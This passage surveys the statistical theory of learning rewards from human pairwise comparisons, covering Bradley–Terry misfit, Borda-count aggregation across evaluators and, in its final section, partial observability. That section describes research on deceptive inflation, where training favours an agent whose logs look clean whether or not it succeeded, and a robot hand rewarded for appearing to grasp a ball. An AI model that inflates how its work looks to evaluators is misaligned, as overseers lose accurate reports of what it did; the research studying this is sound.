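The converse is also true. If the sum is zero for every triple, one can pick any response as a reference, give it a score of zero, and set every other response's score to its log-odds of beating the reference. The condition on triples then ensures that these scores give the right log-odds for all other pairs.

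*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for random responses. It studies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses the same formula. The paper defines the *triangle-curl* as the average, over random triples, of the square of the sum, and proves that it is zero if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. A larger network can remove the error that comes from a limited set of reward functions, but it can't reduce the triangle-curl, which is a property of the preferences.

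Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. These majorities rank the options consistently, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two comparisons. That sum is 0.995 + 0.995 = 1.99, while the log-odds of preferring A to C are only 0.405. For the model to hold, evaluators would have to prefer A to C with odds of about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time.

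These rates also fail a weaker test, *strong stochastic transitivity*. It requires that, if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the rate at which A beats C is at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues point out that any model with one score per response and an increasing curve has this property. A rate of 60% therefore rules out all such models, including Thurstone–Mosteller. The spelling example passes the weaker test and fails only the stricter one, while a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, fails both.

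Multiplying odds can be unreliable even when the model is nearly right. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) finds that when preferences are strong, a small change in the rate for one pair can greatly change the predicted rate for another. For example, suppose A and B each beat a terrible response 99% of the time. The model infers that A and B are equally good. If A's rate were 99.9%, the model would predict that A beats B 91% of the time. If evaluators also clicked the wrong button on 1% of comparisons, that prediction would drop to about 65%.

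### What comparison data contain

One can also start from the data and ask when a reward function could summarize them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define the *conditional preference distribution* as the probability that one response beats another, given the prompt and that the dataset compares the two responses. Every comparison dataset has such a distribution, whatever process produced the labels.

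They prove that Bradley–Terry can represent this distribution if and only if the ratio of the two possible outcomes factorizes. For a prompt $x$, some positive function $h$ must satisfy

$$\frac{P(x,\ A \text{ wins},\ B \text{ loses})}{P(x,\ B \text{ wins},\ A \text{ loses})} = \frac{h(x,A)}{h(x,B)}$$

for every pair that appears in the data. The function $h$ plays the part of Luce's strengths, and its logarithm is the reward.

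A developer can guarantee that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds by drawing winners and losers independently. Suppose a good source writes response A with probability 60% and response B with probability 30%, a bad source writes them with probabilities 20% and 30%, and the developer always labels the good source's response as the winner. A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loses to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 75% of their comparisons. The reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad one, which is log 3 for A and 0 for B. With these rewards, the Bradley–Terry model also predicts that A wins with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 75%.

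Bradley–Terry fits this dataset perfectly, although no evaluator took part. The reward measures how much more typical a response is of the good source than of the bad one, and whether that matches what anyone wants depends on the sources. A perfect fit therefore shows that a reward function can summarize the data, but not that the function describes someone's values.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If Bradley–Terry can represent the preference probabilities, then some process with independent winners and losers would give the same probabilities, though the real process may differ. They warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which someone made the winning response by editing the losing one, since the two are then closely related. The pair with the spelling mistake is an example.

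### What training returns when the model is wrong

If no reward function fits the true preference probabilities, maximum likelihood still returns one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the estimate converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to those probabilities. The closest model is the one with the lowest average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the expected loss in log-probability from using the model's win rate instead of the true one. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward function depends on which pairs the developer chose to show.

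In the example with rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, the differences are large:

| Comparisons in the data | A over B | B over C | A over C | Reward of A minus reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 73% | 73% | 60% | none fits |
| All three pairs equally often | 61% | 61% | 72% | 0.93 |
| A and C never together | 73% | 73% | 88% | 1.99 |
| Almost always A with C | 55% | 55% | 60% | 0.41 |

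The evaluators are the same in every row, and more labels of the same kind would not remove the differences between rows. A ranks first in every row, but the size of the reward gap between A and C still matters. RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for deviating from a reference model. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A over C by the exponential of the reward gap. That factor is 1.5 for the last row and 7.3 for the row in which A and C are never compared with each other.

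The choice of pairs can also change which option the model ranks first. In the earlier example of uneven attention, the log-odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, and the model ranked B first when each pair was compared equally often. Without the comparisons of A with C, the model would fit the other two log-odds exactly and rank A first.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence result on simulated data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward function fitted them, but the closest reward function stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, while for the unaltered preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The learned reward looks correct here because the researchers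 chose an alteration that didn't affect the closest reward function. Evaluators' preferences may violate the Bradley–Terry assumption in ways that do.

Other theorems allow for misfit by adding terms to their guarantees. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves consistency results that hold when Bradley–Terry is wrong, with extra terms for the approximation error. Wills and colleagues bound the lowest achievable loss by a term for the network's limits plus a term for the triangle-curl. They then use a standard result to show that accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model agrees with the evaluator, falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss.

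In the running example with equal comparisons, the excess loss is about 0.03 per comparison, so the bound allows accuracy up to 25 percentage points below the best. The actual shortfall is zero, because the fitted model agrees with the majority on all three pairs. However, a model can predict the preferred response correctly even when its reward gaps are several times too large or too small, and training uses those gaps.

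### Which comparisons the data need

Even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, a finite dataset may not determine the scores. If A wins all its comparisons, raising A's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that maximum likelihood has a unique finite solution, up to adding a constant to every score, if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

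A chatbot dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair fails Ford's condition for every prompt, since one response wins the only comparison. Training still works to some extent because the reward model computes scores from features that many responses share, rather than fitting each score separately, so a comparison on one prompt affects scores on others. A penalty on large scores also keeps them finite, but it then partly determines the gaps between them.

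Pukdee and colleagues therefore define *connectivity* in terms of the reward functions the learner can represent. Take any two of them, $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair of responses. Then

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f - g)},$$

where the variance is taken within each prompt. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on every training comparison and still disagree about the responses that matter. If every item has its own score, $\lambda$ is a standard measure of how well a graph holds together, and it is zero when the comparisons split the items into separate groups. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it measures how much the compared responses vary in the least-varied direction, which is what Cho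 and Sun's assumption of non-degenerate features is about.

The other quantity is the *margin*, the true difference in reward between two responses. A small error can reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal rewards but not of two that are far apart. For data that follow Bradley–Terry and a learner that can represent the true reward, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

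$$\Pr\big(\text{margin} \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2 \lambda}$$

for any threshold $k$. Here $D$ is a constant and $C_n$ shrinks as the data grow and rises with the complexity of the set of reward functions. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and 70% have a margin of at least 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the first term by 20 percentage points but divides the second by four, which is worthwhile only when data are scarce or connectivity is poor.

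In their simulations, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
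|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity to a mismatch between datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general requests. The pattern roughly fits their theory, though PKU-SafeRLHF has by far the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. Four datasets can't establish much, and the margins come from learned rewards because the true ones are unknown. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than people. A reward model gives each response one score, so its labels can't contain cycles, and the experiment therefore doesn't test whether human preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

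### Do human comparisons pass the tests?

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) assert in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences contain cycles, because different attributes dominate in different comparisons. This could happen if evaluators choose the more accurate response when they notice a difference in accuracy, and otherwise the better-written one. Suppose response A is slightly better written than B, and B than C, while C is slightly more accurate than B, and B than A. If only the difference in accuracy between C and A is large enough to notice, evaluators choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi give no measurements of how often such cycles occur.

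*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that majority preferences can also form cycles when each person's ranking is consistent but the rankings differ. The small misfit that Xing found in pooled votes is therefore weak evidence about any one person's judgements.

The triple test is hard to run on the usual data, which has only two responses per prompt and so contains no triples. Two scores can be chosen to match any win rate strictly between 0 and 100%, so Bradley–Terry can't fail on any single prompt. Yet the trained policy chooses among a vast number of possible responses to that prompt, and the model has to rank them all. Evaluators who rank several responses at once do provide triples, but a single ranking can't contain a cycle. Splitting it into pairs would therefore hide any cycle that would appear if the evaluator compared the responses two at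 a time.

A developer could collect the right data by repeatedly showing evaluators all three pairs from a set of three responses. In the example with rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, 100 independent labels per pair would give a sum of 1.58 with a standard error of about 0.38, which is more than enough to reject the model. Detecting a violation of 0.2 at two standard errors would take about 1,400 labels per pair. To make this practical, a developer would have to pool many triples and ask different people, and then a failed test might reflect disagreement among the evaluators.

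The Bradley–Terry model predicts that when two responses' rewards differ by 1, 27% of evaluators will choose the worse one. Because the model predicts some disagreement, agreement rates alone can't show whether real disagreements follow its formula. Disagreement is still sometimes mistaken for evidence of misfit, as in *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis that takes published figures on annotator agreement to imply that real preferences depart from Bradley–Terry by 6 to 14 percentage points.

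Guo also claims that any misfit, however small, sharply raises the number of comparisons needed to rank $n$ responses, to the order of $n^2/\gamma^2$ for a misfit of $\gamma$. The proof does not support this. In it, the ordinary requirement still holds below a threshold, which contradicts the theorem, and the calculation above the threshold yields a lower bound of only $\log n/(4\gamma^2)$. For 500 responses and a misfit of 0.08, that is about 240 comparisons, while the claimed rate gives 39 million. The better-supported concern about misfit is that training converges to a reward that depends on which pairs are compared, and collecting more labels does not fix this.

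### Doing without a single score

If preferences are cyclic, a learner can drop the scores and estimate each pair's win rate directly, as general preference models do. But a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and evaluators will compare only some of them. Guarantees for these methods therefore replace Bradley–Terry with another structural assumption that lets the learner infer the missing win rates.

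A developer then needs a new definition of the best policy, because there is no reward to maximize. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that evaluators prefer. It seeks a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If evaluators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, the solution is to produce each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave the same response would lose 80% of the time to one of the others, but this mixture wins half its comparisons against each of the three.

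The guarantee concerns win rates and requires accurate estimates of them for any pair of responses the competing policies might produce. It also defines success by evaluators' choices. If evaluators' preferences form a cycle because they miss small differences in accuracy, the method will reproduce that error, whereas someone trying to recover their values would want to correct it.

If evaluators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time, Nash learning always picks A, regardless of how often each pair appears, as long as the learner has good estimates of all three rates. If evaluators never compared A with C, a general preference model would need a further assumption to estimate that win rate. Bradley–Terry supplies one and predicts 88%, which is 28 percentage points too high.

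## One preference shared by all evaluators

Developers collect labels from many people, but the usual recovery theorems, such as Cho and Sun's, assume that one reward function describes everyone. Every label counts as a noisy report of that reward, so if two people choose differently, one of them must have made a mistake.

Some models let evaluators differ in how reliable they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models the difference in reward between two responses as the same for all evaluators. An evaluator's log-odds of preferring one response to the other are this difference multiplied by her reliability, which depends on characteristics such as age. Reliability is negative for people who tend to pick the worse response.

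Suppose most evaluators want detailed answers and a minority want short ones. This model can fit both groups, but only by treating the minority as reliably choosing bad answers. Multiplying the shared reward and everyone's reliability by −1 would leave every choice probability the same, but the model would then treat the majority as reliably choosing bad answers. Liu and colleagues rule out this reversal by fixing part of the reliability formula in advance.

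### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the evaluator's identity, her mood and the instructions she was following.

In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. If reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%, the average student gains 3.2 units. But an answer that leaves the grants out is still preferred in 80% of comparisons.

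Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data orders responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then make each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, apart from a correction for any penalty on large scores. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response that wins most often gets the highest score.

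For one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the order of her rewards, but with a mixed population the two can come apart. Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, 45% rank B over C over A, and everyone chooses without error:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1.52 |
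| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but B has the highest average win rate and so the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although B actually loses to A. It also ranks the options B, A, C, an order that nobody in the population holds.

B leads because every evaluator prefers it to C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned order generally depends on how often each response appears in the data. In this example, A comes first if C makes up less than a tenth of the sampled responses. A developer could therefore change the winner from A to B by sampling C more often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term "ballot design" for the choice of which outputs to show, the instructions and the comparison format.

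To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer. For 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. The changes required were often moderate. But Pew's respondents picked an answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, so these figures depend on a model that converts the shares of answers into rewards.

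Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who want A all claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win.

### The same choices with different averages

Many people would say that the right target is the response with the highest average utility. Comparisons do not determine which one that is. Both rows below produce exactly the choices in the example:

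| | Utilities of A, B, C for the 55% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 45% | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters care more | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 5.5 | 1.45 |
| B's supporters care more | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.1 | 5.05 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of the averages, even from unlimited comparisons. The fitted reward can get this order wrong even when majorities agree with it. In the top row, C's mean is 0.45, so the averages rank the options A, B, C, and a majority agrees on every pair, but the fitted reward puts B first.

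One might try to make people's utilities comparable by rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. A's mean would then be 0.55. B's would be 0.45 plus 0.55 times the value that A's supporters place on B, which could be anything between 0 and 1. B has the higher mean if that value is above about 0.18. Assuming that each person's options are evenly spaced gives the Borda count, which puts the value at 0.5 and B's mean at 0.725.

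Noise in a single person's choices is helpful because how often she errs shows how much she cares. Pooling anonymous labels hides this information. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time. Everyone might value A more by 0.4, or 70% of people might value A more by 1.8 while the other 30% value B more by 10. In the second case, B's mean is higher by about 1.7. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who gave which label, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned under any continuous model of choice.

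However, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward does order responses by average utility if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each response's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for all responses. This assumption describes passing misjudgements reasonably well. It fits lasting differences in values less well, because people disagree much more about some responses than about others. In the admissions example, they disagree much more about the grants than about most other content.

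### Recovering the mix from richer data

A learner could try to find the whole distribution of preferences instead of an average. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one two-way comparison per person is not enough to do this, however many people take part. If half the population has some set of preferences and the other half has exactly the opposite, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

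Asking each person to choose among three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose half the evaluators like long answers and half like short ones, so that long, medium and short answers have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one group and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. When people compare any two of the answers, half choose each one. When they choose among all three, 44% choose the long answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the short one. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third of the choices.

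Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. For the result to hold, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary from person to person. The features must vary enough, including around zero, and the responses a person sees must be unrelated to her preferences. The distribution of weights also can't have very heavy tails.

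The theorem also assumes that each person's choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and therefore obey Luce's axiom. The learner can then attribute any departure from the axiom in the pooled data to differences between people. If individuals themselves violate the axiom, as they may when two of the options are nearly identical buses, the learner may infer a mix of preferences that doesn't exist.

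Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the learner trained a separate language model for each personality it inferred. For the two opposites, the best of these models predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when users chose between two phrases, and 58.4% for both when users chose among three. Models trained with the personalities known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so the models trained on inferred personalities achieved less than half of the possible gain.

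Another way is to collect many labels from each person and fit that person's preferences separately. The number of labels needed per person then grows with the number of features in the reward, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

### What direct alignment can achieve

Shirali and colleagues study direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, and aim for the policy with the highest average reward across groups of users.

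It helps to know which labels came from the same person. The average of people's choice probabilities differs from the probability computed from their average reward, and the main part of the difference depends on how much rewards vary between people. That variation can't be measured from anonymous labels, but a developer who has pairs of labels from the same person can use them to approximately correct the training objective.

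If someone from each group labels every comparison, there is a method that finds the right policy given enough data. It uses only the comparisons on which all the groups agree. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and A's reward exceeds B's by 3 for one group and by −1 for the other. Both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, and dividing by the number of groups gives 1, which is the average difference in reward.

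The other 71% of comparisons go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for direct alignment when there are more than three groups, because any training objective that leads to the right policy has to ignore comparisons that aren't unanimous. With ten groups and evenly matched responses, only about one comparison in 500 would be unanimous. A developer can avoid this by training a reward model for each group and averaging them, but that takes more computation and requires knowing who belongs to which group.

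Their experiment with a real language model suggests that ignoring disagreement does not always do much harm. They relabelled a chatbot dataset using three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%.

All these averages assume that one unit of log-odds represents the same amount of utility for everyone. In the example with two groups, the group that favours A by 3 might just choose more carefully. If its $\beta$ is 6 and the other group's is 0.5, the true differences in utility are 0.5 and −2, so B has the higher average. The problem of uneven care therefore arises between people as well as between one person's choices, and knowing who gave each label doesn't solve it.

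Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoid the need to know evaluators' identities by recording how long each choice takes. They assume that an evaluator gathers evidence at a rate set by the difference in utility between her options and decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. They prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if every label comes from a different anonymous person.

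The method works on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times. But it requires all evaluators to have the same threshold, or a hasty evaluator will look like one with strong feelings. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times.

### When aggregation is the aim

A defender of the standard method can reply that nobody expects one reward function to describe everyone. A company that releases a single chatbot has to compromise between its users, and a reward learned from many people is one way to do it.

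The company gets a compromise, a Borda count over the sampled responses. Responses that appear more often get more weight, and people who give more labels have more votes. This has some appeal. In the voting example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of people. The Borda count also gives little weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

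People who think the majority should decide would want A, which Nash learning would choose. People who care about average utility object, conversely, that the fitted reward gives too little weight to how much is at stake for each person. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) likewise finds that standard training can overweight weak preferences and underweight strong ones.

Another possible aim is to help whoever is worst off, but comparisons don't show who that is, because they leave the zero point of each person's reward undetermined. Suppose response A gives one group a reward of 3 and another group 0, while response B gives them 1 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 under A and 1 under B, so B looks fairer. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but the lowest reward is then 3 under A and 1 under B, so A looks fairer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules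 that combine the groups' rewards for each response separately, only a weighted sum avoids this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid it by minimizing the largest regret of any group. Regret is a difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to both doesn't affect it.

Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such rules as a social and policy question and advise against treating the trained policy as a statement of what a population values. This seems right, and it limits what the defence achieves. If the aim is a Borda count, proving convergence to the fitted reward shows only that the votes are counted correctly.

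### What an even split means

Before choosing a rule, a developer would want to know whether people disagree at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a pair of responses, A and B, that splits evaluators evenly. Each evaluator might be choosing at random. Half might always choose A while the other half always choose B. Or everyone might consider the responses tied and pick one at random because the form requires an answer. A developer should probably average out the noise in the first case, personalize in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

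Anonymous forced choices provably reveal only the overall split. A lopsided split narrows the possible share of ties, but not by much. If 70% of labels favour A, the share of ties could still be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Asking the same person twice separates noise from stable division. Score each label as 1 for A and −1 for B, so that the product of two labels is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. If two labels disagree with probability $D$, their product averages $1 - 2D$. Saravanan and colleagues define *persistent disagreement* $\tau$ as the variance, across people, of each person's average label. It equals the average product for two labels from one person minus the average product for labels from two different people, so

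$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}}).$$

If different people disagree on 40% of labels and a person disagrees with herself on 15%, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. This measure would be 0 if everyone had the same tendencies and 1 if half the people always chose A and the rest always chose B. These numbers would fit a population in which 77% of people choose A 92% of the time and the other 23% choose B 92% of the time.

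Ties need a different test. If the form lets people abstain, the share who abstain measures ties, refusals and similar responses together. However, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reported that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties and that no substantial preference dataset had recorded them. It added that forcing a choice had probably pushed the data toward the Bradley–Terry model.

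The repeat test could be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues bound the number of labels that is enough to sort every pair of responses into the right category, when each pair is at least some margin $\Gamma$ away from the thresholds between categories. For $Q$ pairs of responses and an error probability of $\delta$, the number of repeated labels per pair is

$$n \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}.$$

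With a margin of 0.1, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of error, the bound for each pair of responses is 3,200 × log(12,000), or about 30,000 people who each label the pair twice. Each pair also needs about 120,000 single labels and 1,900 labels with the option to abstain.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and are probably much larger than needed. A normal approximation gives about 1,200 repeats per pair if the overall split is already known accurately. In simulations with somewhat larger margins, Saravanan and colleagues reliably identified the right category using at most 64 repeats and 64 labels with abstention, plus 512 single labels. Even so, chatbot datasets often have one label per pair of responses, so a developer could collect this many labels only for a small sample.

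All their experiments use synthetic data, which satisfy the assumptions of the proofs. One assumption is that a person's two labels are independent given her stable tendencies, but a real person may remember her first answer. If she repeated it half the time, the 15% rate of self-disagreement would fall to 7.5%, and the estimate of persistent disagreement would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. If she changed her mind between the two labels, the test would count the change as noise.

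Two evaluators who interpret the instructions differently will disagree just as consistently as two who want different things, so even persistent disagreement does not necessarily mean that evaluators have different values.

### Disagreement in real datasets

Real data suggest that this last possibility is common. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found that disagreements in preference datasets often came from unclear tasks, differences in response style or refusals to answer, not just from labelling errors.

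The clearest measured effect comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which evaluators judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, without giving the combined model any information about which instructions applied. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

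| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In the combined model, a response's helpfulness often outweighed its harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that give each response a range of scores instead of one. In one such model, the text of a response explained an estimated 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the best case, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

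This shows that a developer can sometimes detect hidden context without knowing what it is. But the method assumes that the scores of two compared responses vary independently when it estimates the spread of scores. The impossibility theorem for averages also still applies to it. HH-RLHF was a favourable case, because the researchers knew about the two sets of instructions and could check the result.

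To account for differences between people, a developer needs to know who gave each label. PRISM, a dataset that Liu and colleagues describe, has feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, along with details such as their religion, education and employment. With data like these, a developer can link labels from the same person, as the correction for direct alignment requires. But to calculate persistent disagreement for a pair of responses, the developer would also have to show the same people the same pair again.

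## Full observability: evaluators who see everything

Evaluators who share the same values and follow Bradley–Terry exactly can still reward the wrong behaviour if they are mistaken about what happened. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, who were watching videos, thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave it positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite this as an early example of a problem that grows as AI systems take on work that people find hard to evaluate.

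The usual recovery theorems exclude such mistakes by assuming *full observability*, which can mean three things:

- The evaluator sees everything that happened. In practice, someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran.
- The evaluator understands what she sees. A proof can be on the screen from the first line to the last without her being able to tell whether it is correct.
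- The learner knows what the evaluator saw. If she skims a log of a thousand lines, nobody knows which lines she read.

### Judging from an incomplete record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when evaluators don't see everything. An agent does a task and leaves a record, such as a log file. The evaluator sees the record $o$ but not the full course of events $s$. From the record she forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, the probability she gives to each possible course of events. If $G(s)$ is the true return, she judges the record by the return she expects:

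$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

When the evaluator compares two records, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with $V$ in place of the true return. She is therefore as rational as the usual theorems require and lacks only information. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those she causes.

If the evaluator saw everything, the value she assigns to a record, $V(o)$, would equal the return of the events behind it, $G(s)$, and her comparisons would determine every return up to a constant. An ordinary learner is built on the assumption that she does see everything, so it treats her choices as judgements of the events themselves. If a given course of events always leaves the same record, then with unlimited data the learner scores each course of events by how good its record looks to her. Training then selects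 the policy with the highest expected score.

For example, suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and two agents each succeed half the time, so both have a true return of 0.5. The first leaves a confirmation after a success and an error message after a failure, so its average score is also 0.5. The second leaves a clean record whatever happens. The evaluator believes that a clean record means success with probability 0.9, so she scores it 0.9 every time. Training on the score therefore selects the second agent, and would do so even if that agent never succeeded, because its score doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

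The evaluator may have been right that 90% of clean records meant success among the agents she had seen before, and training may then have selected an agent that also leaves a clean record when it fails. Lang and colleagues point out that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves. Such a reasoner would know that the agent succeeds half the time and score its clean records 0.5, but she could give that score without looking at the records.

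### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a course of events as the amount by which its score exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the score falls short. They write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages of these errors under a policy $\pi$. In the example, the evaluator overrates the second agent's failures by 0.9 and underrates its successes by 0.1, so the averages are 0.45 and 0.05.

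They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher expected score.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

Overjustification is a fault even though it leaves the evaluator better informed, because informing the evaluator takes too much away from the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

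Their main theorem compares a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly optimal with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that gets the highest expected score. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To see why, write $J$ for the expected true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the expected score. The gap between them is the difference between the two errors:

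$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher score and a lower true return than $\pi^*$, so the gap between its score and its true return is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error together with the higher score is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower true return is called overjustification.

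The theorem does not apply to the two agents with equal true returns, because neither is worse than the other. The second agent still meets the definition of deceptive inflation. If it succeeded only 40% of the time and the first agent were the best available, the theorem would apply as well.

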